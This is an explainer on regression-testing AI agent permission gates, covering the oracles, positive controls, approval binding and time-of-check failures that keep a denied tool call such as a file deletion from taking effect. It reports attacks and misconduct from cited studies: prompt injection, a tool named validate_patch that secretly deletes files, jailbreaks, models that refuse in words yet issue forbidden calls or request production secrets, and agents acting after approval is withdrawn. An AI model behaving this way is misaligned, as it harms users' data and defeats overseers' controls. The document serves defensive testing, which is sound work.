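# Regression tests for safety guarantees: checking that a denied action never executes

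## What does it mean that a denied action never executes?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and other code carries them out. The model's output includes tool calls, which are requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as `delete_file` on a certain file. Before a tool call runs, code called a gate decides whether to allow it. Developers want the gate to guarantee that an action the policy denies never executes. Regression tests for that guarantee are automated checks that developers rerun after every change to the software, and that fail if a denied action has run.

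The guarantee matters because agents now hold real permissions. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) cites reports of software engineering agents that deleted production databases or tried to wipe a user's entire system. Such harm can start with a model's mistake, text that an attacker planted in a document, or a tool that behaves differently from its description. A gate has to work in all these cases and keep working as developers rewrite the code around it.

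A gate can allow a tool call, deny it, or hold it and ask a person. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* reports that security specialists at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a training organisation, recommend a human checkpoint for every high-impact action, however confident the software is. For this guarantee, a held action counts as denied until somebody approves it. If the call would delete a file and the file disappears before anyone has approved it, the gate has failed. An approval should also cover only the call in question. In *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling how information flows through agents, approval can come from fixed rules, a human reviewer or a second AI model, but it covers one call in its exact final form and does not authorise later calls.

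### A running example

Suppose an agent has two tools, `read_file` and `delete_file`, and works on a machine with a directory `/scratch` for temporary files. The policy denies any deletion outside `/scratch`.

An agent can come to delete a file in three ways. In an interactive session, a user types a request and the model responds with a tool call. A scheduled job starts the same agent every night to clear away old files. The agent can also start a helper agent, a second model that makes its own tool calls, and hand it part of the task. All three end with a file being removed from the disk, but the code between the request and the removal may well differ.

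The nightly job also shows why a held action has to count as denied. If the gate requires a person's approval at three in the morning, nobody is there to give it, so the file stays.

### Where the rule can sit

A developer can put the rule about `/scratch` into the model's instructions, into a classifier, or into deterministic code.

The instructions, or system prompt, are text that the model receives before the user's request. A line forbidding deletions outside `/scratch` takes almost no effort to add and probably prevents many accidents, but it only influences what the model proposes. A web page or file that the agent reads can contain contrary instructions, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The AWS and SANS specialists warn that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden".

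A classifier, often a second language model acting as a judge, estimates whether each proposed action breaks the rule. Some rules are hard to enforce any other way. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a single-author theoretical preprint, describes an email and payments assistant that must not send personal information to unapproved recipients. Whether a message contains personal information depends on its meaning, which only a fallible judge can evaluate. The judge has a false-alarm rate, the share of permitted actions it flags, and a miss rate, the share of forbidden actions it lets through. Ray uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that for any given information, each miss rate has a lowest possible false-alarm rate, which no combination of judges working from the same information can beat. It is therefore usually impossible to guarantee that a forbidden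 action never executes without blocking everything. A judge that misses one violation in a hundred has about a 63% chance of letting at least one through over a hundred independent attempts.

AgentBouncer gives an idea of what a good judge achieves in practice. It uses a language model to rule on the requests that an agent's tools make to the operating system. Joos and Pradel, who designed it, tested it on 340 attacks and found that it cut the share that succeeded from 99.41% to 10.59%, which left 36 successful attacks.

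Deterministic code always gives the same output for the same input. It can check whether a file lies outside `/scratch`, because that depends only on the file's location and requires no judgment about meaning. Ray's assistant has a similar rule, a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, which code can enforce with a counter per recipient. Fixed rules fail in a different way, because they cover only the cases their writers thought of. In one of Joos and Pradel's attacks, a set of hand-written rules had no entry for the malicious call and allowed it, while refusing seven harmless calls.

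Developers combine the three, using instructions to reduce the number of forbidden requests, a classifier to handle questions of meaning, and code to enforce rules that can be stated exactly. But a guarantee that a denied action never executes requires the code. The AWS and SANS guidance similarly treats a policy engine that checks every tool call, and denies any call that no rule permits, as the most critical pattern in agent security.

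### The guarantee as a statement about runs

A run, or trace, is one history of the system: a sequence of steps, each of which changes its state. Stated over runs, the guarantee reads:

> For every run σ, step i and action a, if the policy denies a at step i of σ, then the effect of a does not occur at that step.

In symbols: ∀σ ∀i ∀a: denied(a, σ, i) → ¬effect(a, σ, i).

The formula mentions the policy but not the gate, so it rules out more than wrong answers from the gate. A deletion that the policy denies could still execute in three ways: the gate might wrongly allow it, faulty code downstream might perform it after the gate refuses, or the nightly job might delete the file without calling the gate. Each violates the formula, but a test that calls the gate on its own and compares its answer with the expected one can detect only the first.

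The formula also doesn't test whether the policy itself is correct. If somebody wrote the wrong directory into the policy, the guarantee can hold while the agent deletes the wrong files. This is a small worry for a rule about one directory, but a serious one for more complex requirements. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

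The word "effect" also matters. One of Joos and Pradel's attacks uses a tool named `validate_patch`, which checks a proposed code change as advertised and then silently deletes a system file. The tool call doesn't mention the deletion, so a gate that reads only tool calls has no basis for blocking it. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the boundary of an isolated environment, identifies this as the limit of monitors placed where tools start, since they cover only the actions that an agent declares. Joos and Pradel also ran the attack against a defence that watches operating system events and kills the offending process. It correctly identified the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone, so by the formula the denied action had executed.

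Finally, the policy decision must be the one in force at step i, when the effect would occur. An agent may act on an approval that somebody has since withdrawn. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) addresses this problem by checking authorisation when an effect becomes permanent.

### Safety and liveness

"No denied action executes" is a safety property. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) divides what one can prove about a program into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. An example of a liveness property is "Every file in `/scratch` that the user asks the agent to delete eventually disappears." The guarantee about denied actions also fits Lamport's definition of an invariant, an assertion that is always true during execution.

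The exact definitions came later. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, model a run as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences, namely the runs that satisfy it. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P:

For every run σ not in P, there is an i such that no run beginning with the first i states of σ is in P.

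In other words, the bad thing happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards repairs it. The guarantee meets this definition. If a run violates it, a denied deletion took effect at some step, and every run that begins with the same steps up to that point contains the same deletion, even if the file is later restored from a backup. This argument assumes that the policy's answer at step i depends only on what has happened up to then. It would not cover a policy that permits a deletion on condition that somebody approves it the following week.

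A liveness property can still be satisfied after any finite sequence of events. If a test waits an hour and the file in `/scratch` is still there, the test hasn't refuted the property, since the file might disappear a minute later. Adding a deadline, such as "within ten seconds", makes the requirement a safety property, which a test can refute. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the requirement that an agent be both obedient and useful splits into two parts that need different evidence.

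Under this split, a gate that refuses everything satisfies the guarantee. Ray therefore separates soundness (no forbidden effect gets through) from transparency (the gate leaves compliant behaviour alone). Blocking can also fail to produce safe work. Dantas and colleagues describe an experiment in which a safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions by agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still finished fewer than one task in twenty correctly and without a violation, because they found different unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study, and the reviewers ask for an independent replication before anyone relies on the figures.

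Safety properties also suit gates because a gate must decide before an irreversible action happens, using only what has happened so far. Ray proves that a deterministic gate that must leave compliant runs unchanged can enforce only safety policies, and only those for which it can recognise the permitted beginnings of a run. It cannot enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it must decide on the payment before any confirmation comes, and blocking the payment would change runs in which the confirmation would have followed. Applying the rule about `/scratch` requires no information about the future.

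Under this definition, one test run in which a denied deletion executes disproves the guarantee, but a finite number of passing runs proves nothing about the runs that weren't tested. The violation occurs in a finite part of the run, so a developer can record it and try to replay it. Lamport pointed out that the steps of a program with several processes can interleave in too many ways for anyone to test them all. If the main agent and its helper take ten steps each, there are already 184,756 possible orders, before anyone varies the file names. If the system is unbounded, there is no limit to the number of runs to check. Statistics can put a limit on the failure rate, and a proof can cover every run of a model of the system, but each relies on its own assumptions.

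The US Air Force faced the same asymmetry fifty years ago with "tiger teams", specialists who tried to break into its computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, observed that such a team can reveal flaws, but that if it finds none, the system's security remains unknown. Every team he knew of had found flaws.

### Every path has to pass the gate

Anderson's report also describes the reference monitor, an idea that most later thinking about gates draws on. A reference monitor checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that implements it must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough to analyze and test completely. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder from the same decade, gave the second requirement its usual name,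 complete mediation. The tutorial says the system must check every access to every object for authority, and it explicitly includes start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when code tends to run outside its normal route.

Anderson illustrated the requirement with a real failure. On the HIS 635 computer, running the GCOS III operating system, a hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write data on external devices, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. Counting the operating system as part of the security mechanism would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many for anyone to analyse. Anderson's second volume concludes that the check must apply to all programs, including the operating system.

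The running example could easily have the same failure. Suppose a developer puts the gate in the interactive session's code. Every deletion a user requests there passes through the gate, and every test of the session succeeds, but the nightly job bypasses the gate by calling `delete_file` directly. By Anderson's reasoning, the developer can either route the job through the gate or treat all of the job's code as part of the gate and examine it just as closely. Ordinary use is unlikely to expose the problem because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, it seldom exercises the improper paths.

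Moving the gate into `delete_file` itself would cover the session, the job and the helper at once, but it would miss a future tool that removes files as a side effect, as `validate_patch` does. Some designs therefore place the gate at a lower level. AgentBouncer intercepts requests to the operating system before the kernel, the system's core, executes them. The tools run in a separate container so that they cannot modify AgentBouncer or switch it off. *Kairos* puts the agent in an isolated environment whose only channel to the outside is the one its monitor controls. Working at a lower level takes time, and AgentBouncer added an average of 47 seconds per harmless task. A low-level gate also needs extra information to match a request to its task.

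Formal proof does not remove the need for coverage. In *Agenra* (2026), a language for agent permissions, the functions that check each call have proofs in Lean, a system for machine-checked mathematics. But the design explicitly assumes that all relevant sends, writes and delegations pass through a point that it models. The proofs cover the decisions these functions make. Whether the nightly job ever calls them depends on the surrounding program, and somebody has to establish that separately.

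### What a regression test adds

A regression test is a test that developers rerun after every change to check that existing behaviour still works. In the running example, the test creates a file outside `/scratch`, makes the agent software process a `delete_file` call for that file, and then checks whether the file is still on disk. If it is gone, the test fails and the developers don't release the change. They need a separate version of the test for the session, the nightly job and the helper. A file also survives if the job crashes early, so each version needs some evidence that it reached the gate, such as a permitted deletion through the same route that must succeed.

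In such a test, a short script can issue the forbidden call in place of the model, so there is no need to wait for a real model to misbehave. This matches the gate's purpose, since *Agenra* aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent deliberately proposes them. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* runs behavioural studies of agents whose instructions state the rule, and separate enforcement studies that check whether services apply the policy even when an agent submits a forbidden action. A regression test for the guarantee belongs with the enforcement studies.

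A monitoring alert reports a violation in the live system after it has occurred, as when the event monitor flagged a deletion too late to prevent it. It can catch violations on paths that nobody thought to test, whereas a regression test covers only the paths and inputs that somebody wrote down. But the regression test runs before the change reaches users, and it runs on a disposable file.

Benchmarks differ from both because they produce rates over a sample. A capability benchmark measures how many tasks an agent completes, and a refusal benchmark measures how often a model declines harmful requests. These rates are useful for comparing systems, but a rate can improve while one path to a denied action stays open. It can also look good for the wrong reason. Among the defences that Joos and Pradel compared, one built on the classifier LlamaGuard avoided the `validate_patch` attack only because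 it refused 31 of 39 harmless tool calls, so the agent never reached the malicious one. Counting successful attacks would make this defence look effective. A regression test avoids that mistake if it issues the forbidden call directly and requires a permitted call on the same path to succeed.

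## How can a test tell that the action did not happen?

A regression test for the guarantee needs an oracle, the part of a test that determines whether the denied deletion took place. The oracle can check what the model said, what verdict the gate returned, whether the agent software dispatched the call (handed it to a tool), or whether the file was deleted. The first three are usually easier to record, but each can look right even when the file is gone.

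### Four things a test can observe

Suppose a user asks the agent from the running example to delete `/home/ana/thesis.txt`. The file lies outside `/scratch`, so the policy denies the deletion.

The model may reply that it isn't allowed to delete files outside `/scratch` and, in the same turn, issue a `delete_file` call for the thesis. The reply and the tool call are separate parts of its output and can contradict each other. A test that only searches the reply for a refusal will pass even though the model issued the call.

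The gate's verdict is better evidence, but other code has to act on it. Suppose the gate returns "deny" for a file deletion, but the calling code stops only if the gate raises an error. The calling code then deletes the file. A test that checks the verdict or the log will still pass, because the gate returned "deny" and the log contains a correct denial with the right file name and time.

A test can observe dispatch by replacing `delete_file` with a mock, a stand-in that only records each call. If the mock records no call, the software never dispatched `delete_file`. The agent can still delete the thesis if it has another tool that removes files through its own function, as `validate_patch` did in Joos and Pradel's attack.

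Dispatch can also be misleading evidence when a call gets no reply. In the benchmark from *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026), a service accepts a request, makes the change permanent and generates a response, which the test software deliberately discards. The agent receives only a timeout, just as it might if nothing had happened. A test that counts the timeout as a failed deletion will be wrong. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a software layer for running agents that records such an outcome as unknown, rather than as an action that didn't happen.

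That leaves the effect, which is also the subject of the guarantee's formal statement. For a deletion, the test has to check the disk. Wang likewise determines outcomes from stored data and a trace of the run, and disregards the agent's final message. Checking effects is more work, because the test needs a disposable file system and developers have to work out where it should look and how long it should wait. The other observations still help developers find the cause of a failure. If the thesis is gone and the log contains a denial, they should examine the code that runs after the gate. If the log contains no verdict, the call probably bypassed the gate.

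### How often words and calls disagree

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how often a model refuses in words but attempts the forbidden call anyway. On 14 and 15 February 2026, they tested six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The developers have since released newer models, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

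The benchmark covers six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In each field the models had four or five mock tools, which returned invented records with planted personal data. Seven scenarios per field contained requests that the policy forbids, most of them using jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model break its rules. Two more contained requests for permitted data. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every scenario with three system prompts: a neutral one, one that told the model to check authorisation before any tool call, and one that encouraged it to call tools freely. They also varied the gate, which was absent, silently recording, or blocking. They repeated each combination three times, which produced 17,420 usable runs.

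Their measure combines two scores. A run x is text-safe if the model's final message contains a refusal and none of the planted personal data. It is call-safe if the model attempted no forbidden call at any point. Then:

GAP(x) = text-safe(x) ∧ ¬call-safe(x)

Under the system prompt that stressed authorisation, roughly 5% of the forbidden-request runs (219) met this condition, including some from each of the six models. The share of textual refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the authorisation prompt to 79.3% (211 of 266 refusals) for GPT-5.2 under the prompt that encouraged tool use. In some GPT-5.2 runs, the reply replaced sensitive values with placeholders, but the arguments of the tool call contained the real values.

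These figures measure attempted calls to mock tools, so no real records were at risk. The text score uses only the final message, which comes after all tool calls, so a model may have fetched the data before refusing to reveal it. The counts also combine runs with and without blocking, and in a blocked run the refusal may only repeat the gate's denial. A test still can't use a refusal as its oracle, because in a real system the forbidden call would already have gone out.

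The comparison between gate settings matters more for testing. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often when the gate blocked them as when it did not. The largest difference for any model was 4.5 percentage points, and none was statistically significant, although the study could reliably detect only differences of 10 to 13 points. Personal data still appeared less often in the final messages of all six models when the gate blocked calls, by 6 to 31 points under the neutral prompt. A filter that removed personal data from the tools' output was active in the same runs and may explain some of this reduction. The study tested its authors' own open-source gate, and nobody else appears to have repeated the measurement.

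This gate's benefit shows up only when the oracle checks outcomes instead of counting attempts. The finding also suggests that developers can't expect a gate to teach a model to stop trying. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified a jailbreak and resolved not to follow it, but then requested four production secrets anyway, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide. The gate was blocking in that run and stopped the requests, which would otherwise have succeeded.

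### Building the test

A test of the gate should therefore check whether the action took effect, and its result shouldn't depend on what a model does. In the pseudocode below, `path` stands for the interactive session, the nightly job or the helper agent.

```
run_test(path):
    token   = new_random_token()
    denied  = create_file("/protected/" + token, content = token)
    allowed = create_file("/scratch/" + token, content = token)

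    path.submit("delete_file", denied)        # the policy denies this
    idle1   = path.wait_until_idle(limit = 60 seconds)
    effect  = not intact(denied, token)

    path.submit("delete_file", allowed)       # the positive control
    idle2   = path.wait_until_idle(limit = 60 seconds)
    control = idle1 and idle2 and not exists(allowed)

    return verdict(control, effect)
```

The test first creates two disposable files. The one in `/protected` provides the effect marker, a harmless, unique trace that appears only if the denied action ran. For a write, the marker can be text that the action would leave behind. For a deletion, it is the disappearance of a file that the test just created. If the test can't create that file, it must stop, because a missing file would look like a deletion.

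*Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026), a study of security fixes in agent frameworks, uses three harmless markers of this kind. The first is a flag in memory that shows whether a dummy function ran. The second is a uniquely named file outside the permitted directory. The third is a check of whether an evaluated expression can reach a forbidden built-in function, which the test never calls.

The random token ties the marker to the current run. Without it, traces from earlier runs can produce false results. In a trial on the framework Agno, Garware deliberately left a marker with a fixed name in place, and the test falsely reported a violation. Garware's main test program compares the marker's content with the current run's token. It reports no violation if the gate blocks the action and only an old marker remains, but it does report one if the action overwrites the old marker with the new token.

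Next, the test submits the forbidden call through the path's normal entrance. For the nightly job, it starts the job with the protected file on the list of files to delete. No model takes part, because a test that relies on a model to attempt the forbidden call can pass without ever sending the gate anything to deny. In Cartagena and Teixeira's results, under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden call in 80% of runs, far more than the other models, but in 74% of runs it called no tool at all. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided the forbidden ones only 11% to 24% of the time.

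The test then waits, because a program may put a deletion in a queue, repeat it after a timeout or hand it to a helper, and a file that is still there after one second may be gone after ten. Cartagena and Teixeira also mention, as a preliminary observation, that some models responded to a denial by trying again with other tools. A fixed pause relies on a guess about how long this takes, so it is better if the software can report that its queue is empty, its helpers have stopped and no retry is pending. If it can't report this before the time limit, the test can't show that the deletion won't happen.

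After the wait, the test checks that the protected file still exists and still contains the token. This check would miss a deletion by the agent if something else restored the file with the same content. If that matters, the test has to record deletions as they happen.

The last step is the positive control. The test sends a request through the same path to delete the file in `/scratch`, which the policy allows, and this file must disappear. If it does, the path was running, the deletion tool worked, and the test could detect a deletion.

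### The three verdicts

The test now has two answers. Let C mean that the control succeeded and E that the effect of the denied action occurred. Garware combines them as follows:

```
                 inconclusive             if ¬C
verdict(C, E) =  violation                if C ∧ E
                 no violation observed    if C ∧ ¬E
```

Garware deliberately limits the third verdict to the call, software version and configuration that the test used. A different call on the same path could still get through.

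Suppose a gate refuses every call, perhaps because an update broke the code that reads the policy. A test without a control would pass because the protected file survives. The gate kept to the guarantee in this run, but the result doesn't show whether it can apply the policy. The test would also pass if it sent its call to a tool that no longer existed. Users will complain about a gate that refuses everything, somebody will soon repair it, and the repaired gate is the one that needs testing. Under Garware's rule, the control fails and the verdict is "inconclusive", which should stop a release just as a violation would.

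In its main case, Garware's test program checks whether an agent framework loads code without permission. The planted code leaves one marker when it starts and a second as its effect. If only the first appears, the forbidden code has run, but the effect or its recording has failed. The program reports this as inconclusive, whereas a test that checked only for the effect would pass.

The rule can hide a real violation when an unrelated component fails. Suppose the nightly job deletes the protected file and then crashes before it reaches the file in `/scratch`. The control fails, so the verdict is "inconclusive", even though the test recorded that the denied deletion happened. Garware acknowledges this limitation and accepts it to avoid false assurances.

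If a test's control fails, a missing file may not prove a violation, because the test itself may be faulty. If the test loaded the wrong policy, the deletion may not have been forbidden, and if a clean-up script ran early, it may have removed both files. Avoiding false assurances is a weaker argument for caution, since a test could avoid them equally well while reporting a violation whenever the effect occurred. The control is needed to interpret the absence of an effect, but a single denied deletion that executes refutes the guarantee, whatever happens afterwards. A sensible compromise is to keep the verdict "inconclusive" but report the missing file with it, so that somebody investigates it as urgently as a violation.

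### Refused for the wrong reason

A test can include a control and check the effect, and still pass because of the wrong piece of code. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in *SecProbe*, a study of how well coding agents repair insecure software. They generated 353 programs with planted vulnerabilities and asked agents to find and fix the vulnerabilities. In one program, a request to change a setting had to include the configuration's current version number and a nonce, a value that the program should accept only once so that nobody can record a valid request and send it again.

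An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 repaired several checks but failed to add the one that compares a nonce with those already used. It then wrote a test that sent the same request twice. The program refused the second request with a conflict error code, so the test passed. But the version check had refused the request, because the first request had changed the version number and made the second out of date.

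Luo and colleagues separated the two checks by sending a request that was valid except that its nonce had already been used. The program accepted it and changed the setting from 22 to 99. A correct reference version refused the same request and left the setting at 22. As a positive control, they sent a request with a fresh nonce, which both versions accepted.

Two other repairs had similar gaps. In one, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol restricted a file server to the intended directory but left an exception in the check on callers, so an unregistered caller could read a restricted file. A test that only requested files outside the directory would have passed, because the program correctly refused those requests. In the other, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 restricted which kinds of data a program would load but left the limit on numbers far too high, so the program stored a value that the policy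 didn't permit. In all three cases, the researchers satisfied the other checks, varied only the condition being tested, and looked at the returned or stored data as well as the error code. Even tests written this carefully miss some defects. Experts who reviewed patches that had passed the project's tests judged 8 out of 100 incomplete.

The same mistake is easy to make with the file deletion. The operating system may refuse to delete the file in `/protected` because it belongs to another user. The test then reports no violation, even if somebody has removed the gate. The deletion in `/scratch` still succeeds because the agent owns that file. If the gate is missing and an administrator later runs the agent from an account with wider permissions, nothing stops it from deleting the protected files.

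One remedy is to make the two files identical, including their owner and permissions, except for their location. A stronger control repeats the denied call after changing only the policy. The test adds `/protected` to the directories where deletion is allowed, creates the file again and submits the same call on the same path. If the file now disappears, the policy had been protecting it. Garware uses this kind of control for the framework PraisonAI, which a later section covers. Once the operator's permission is switched on, the same planted code must run.

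### Declaring the effects in advance

A test for one file only has to check for one effect, but a larger suite involves many tools, so its developers have to decide beforehand which effects are acceptable. Zhang's suite for Agent libOS contains 33 tasks covering areas such as files, shell commands, helper processes and remote services. Each task specifies its allowed and forbidden effects and follows a scripted plan, so no model is involved.

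If the outcome of an action is unknown, the suite marks the result for that task as invalid. It doesn't infer from a tool's error message that the action failed. Zhang also ran a version that deliberately withheld part of the required evidence, and left it out of the safety figures because the evidence was incomplete. The suite reports the share of unauthorised effects among all the effects that definitely occurred. It also reports the share of wrong denials among allowed actions whose outcome is known, which serves the same purpose as a positive control.

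Zhang ran the same plans on Agent libOS and on three simple alternatives: a wrapper that calls the tools directly, a wrapper that asks for confirmation, and a filter that allows or blocks whole categories of tools.

| System | Unauthorised effects / effects that occurred | Wrong denials / allowed actions with known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Direct wrapper | 20/29 | 0/9 |
| Confirmation wrapper | 20/64 | 0/44 |
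| Category filter | 20/29 | 15/24 |
| Agent libOS | 0/119 | 0/119 |

The category filter wrongly denied 15 of 24 allowed actions and still let through 20 unauthorised effects, as many as the direct wrapper. A high number of refusals therefore does not show that a gate refuses the right things. Those 20 effects also help to interpret Agent libOS's count of zero, because they came from the same plans and show that the suite contains forbidden actions that can succeed when nothing stops them.

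The comparison is limited because Zhang built both the system and the suite, and designed the alternatives to be simple. The suite simulated any effects the alternatives didn't support, so the table doesn't show how real products would perform. Zhang says the figures describe only the tested tasks and don't estimate the risk in open use.

Zhang also removed parts of Agent libOS one at a time. Without the separation between different processes' data, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorised. Without the limit on permissions passed to helper processes, 1 of 120 effects was unauthorised. Removing the approval step at the point where an action reaches a resource produced no unauthorised effects among 118, although one task no longer succeeded. Either other checks cover the same cases, or none of the 33 tasks contains a forbidden action that only the approval step would stop, but the effect counts alone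 don't show which.

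## Which denial counts when permission changes before the action runs?

So far, permission has stayed the same from when a call reaches the gate until the test checks the disk. In practice, it can change in between. Suppose the policy holds every deletion outside `/scratch` until Ana approves it. At noon the agent asks to delete `/home/ana/drafts/old.txt`, and Ana approves. At 12:05 she remembers that she still needs the file and withdraws her approval. At 12:10 the agent deletes the file without checking again whether it has approval.

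The gate correctly allowed the deletion at noon, and the log shows an approved call. But the guarantee depends on what the policy allows when the effect occurs, so the deletion violates it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure, because the program checks a condition and acts on it after it has stopped being true. The same failure can occur if Ana does nothing but somebody replaces the file, rewrites a script she approved or tightens the policy after the check.

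### What an approval binds

An approval is bound to a detail of an action if changing that detail makes the approval invalid. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gateway between agents and production systems that binds each approval to a user, a process, an action, its arguments, a target, an expiry time and a single-use marker. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives a similar list and uses "rebinding" to mean reusing an approval with a different person, task, tool, destination or action. If an approval leaves out one of these details, the agent can change that detail and present a genuine approval for something nobody approved.

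| Detail | What can happen if the approval doesn't bind it |
|---|---|
| Actor | The helper agent uses an approval that Ana gave to the main agent |
| Action | Ana approves reading a file, and the agent deletes it |
| Arguments | Ana approves deleting one file, and the call deletes the whole directory |
| Target | The path is the one Ana saw, but it now leads to a different file |
| Time | The agent deletes the file after Ana has withdrawn her approval |
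| Number of uses | Ana approves one deletion, and the nightly job repeats it whenever a file with that name reappears |

The target is easy to get wrong because the file or directory that a name refers to can change. GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes a defect in the agent program OpenClaw, where an approval to run a script covered the command but not the script's content. If somebody rewrote the script after the approval, OpenClaw would run the new version. The fixed release compares the file with a snapshot from the time of approval and does not run it if it has changed. GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026) describes an approved command that would run in a directory reached through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. The link's destination could change before the command ran.

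Binding the tool, target and arguments does not capture how the agent came to make the call. *Same Action, Different Justification* compares pairs of runs that end in an identical call, where only one run had an authorised route to it. Because the calls are identical, no test of the call alone could tell the two runs apart. Three AI judges that saw only the call scored near zero when the runs differed in what one agent had delegated to another.

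### Seventeen failures in released products

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* collects seventeen published advisories about OpenClaw and the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, in which an approval didn't cover what the software did. Its author fixed the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each advisory had to name a repaired version, an approval or similar permission, and a lasting effect outside that permission's scope. The rules excluded forged approvals, command-parsing errors and actions that ran without any approval. The author also left out four advisories open to more than one reasonable interpretation.

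In five of the seventeen cases, an approval still applied after something changed: a server command was edited, a script was rewritten, a search path led to another program, a link was redirected, or a policy became stricter. In the other twelve, nothing changed between approval and execution. One product showed the user a command without its hidden arguments. Another let an approval for one exact command cover the same program with other arguments. In a third case, an approval for one machine worked on another.

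Developers who treat this problem only as a race between two events would therefore miss most of these cases. Tests for the twelve don't need to control timing. They can approve one call, submit a slightly different one and require a refusal. The sample doesn't show how common either kind is, since thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw and the classification is the author's own. A language model independently applied the rules and agreed with the author on 18 of 21 decisions about what to include.

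An older example comes from Jenkins, a widely used program for building and deploying software. Administrators can approve a build script and later revoke the approval. Jenkins (2024) disclosed that one of its plugins didn't check whether a script still had approval when a user rebuilt an earlier build. The defect affected only scripts whose approval had been revoked, so a test that used a never-approved script would have passed. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* reports a regression check in which the old plugin rebuilt the script after its approval was revoked, while the repaired one blocked the rebuild. Rebuilding worked with a current approval and again once the approval had been restored, which is good evidence that the approval made the difference.

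### Checking at the moment of the effect

Under the paper's proposal to check authorisation when an effect becomes permanent, the component that makes the change must find at least one complete justification for exactly that change. The approval must still be in force, the facts it relied on must still hold, any earlier steps it depends on must be complete, and the agent must still be allowed to act by this route. The check and the change form one atomic step, so nothing else can happen between them.

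An approval is "complete" only if it covers both the file and its current content. Suppose Ana approves deleting `old.txt` while it contains draft 7. She then saves draft 8, approves deleting that too, and withdraws the second approval. If a gate checks separately for a live approval of the file and for any approval of its current content, the first approval passes one check and the withdrawn approval passes the other, even though no live approval covers deleting draft 8. The paper demonstrates this failure only in cases built for the purpose. If two people have each approved the same deletion and one withdraws, the other approval is enough, so a test of withdrawal has to make sure that no second approval covers the file.

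The paper compared four ways of checking, testing each on twelve authorised and twelve unauthorised actions across three small systems. Without any guard, all twelve unauthorised actions took effect. When the resource was rechecked just before acting, nine still took effect, including all three in which permission disappeared after the recheck. The two methods with an atomic check stopped all twelve and let every authorised action through. In a test with LangChain, a framework for building agents, the standard approval feature applied 28 writes after the facts behind the approvals had changed, and an added check refused the same 28.

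These zeros follow largely from the design, because the protected component and the oracle apply the same rule. If that rule omits a relevant fact, neither will account for it. The time overhead looks small, averaging less than a millisecond for an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

The same study shows why telling the agent that permission has been withdrawn isn't enough. Five models worked on tasks in which permission or a related fact changed midway. Without a notice, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused an unauthorised effect in 30 of 36 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 25, although in most runs the agent had no way of finding out about the change. With a timely notice, the counts fell to zero for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and one for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B still caused unauthorised effects in 15 runs. A notice also can't help if the withdrawal arrives after the model's last turn.

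An agent can also invalidate its own approval. All five models sent two approved writes in a single message, and LangChain applied both, even though the first write changed the record that the second approval depended on.

### Forcing the order of events

To test the 12:05 withdrawal, developers need it to land between the check and the deletion. That interval may last less than a millisecond. A test that starts both operations and hopes for the right order will usually miss it, and then passes for the wrong reason. Instead, the test can stop the software at a chosen point, make the change and let it continue:

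```
run_withdrawal_test(path):
    file     = create_protected_file()
    approval = approve("delete_file", file)

    path.pause_between("first check", "deletion")
    path.submit("delete_file", file, approval)
    path.wait_until_paused()

    withdrawal = start_in_background(withdraw, approval)
    in_force   = withdrawal.finished(limit = 5 seconds)

    path.resume()
    path.wait_until_idle()
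    return in_force and not exists(file)      # true = violation
```

The positive control runs the same sequence without withdrawing permission, and the file must disappear. If the software never reaches the pause, the result is inconclusive.

The withdrawal runs in the background because a correct system may make it wait. If the gate locks the approval while it checks and deletes, the withdrawal can't finish until the deletion is over, so a test that waited for the withdrawal before letting the deletion continue would hang. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* includes both versions of this test for LangGraph, another agent framework. A withdrawal placed between the check and the write had to wait if there was a lock; otherwise, the write went ahead after the withdrawal. If the withdrawal times out in a system without such a lock, the test didn't produce the intended order, and someone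 should investigate.

To check expiry without waiting for real time to pass, the test replaces the clock with a counter that it advances itself. In the paper, the test issues a permission at tick 10 that expires at tick 12, then checks that the permission works at tick 12 and fails at tick 13.

### Replays, races and changed targets

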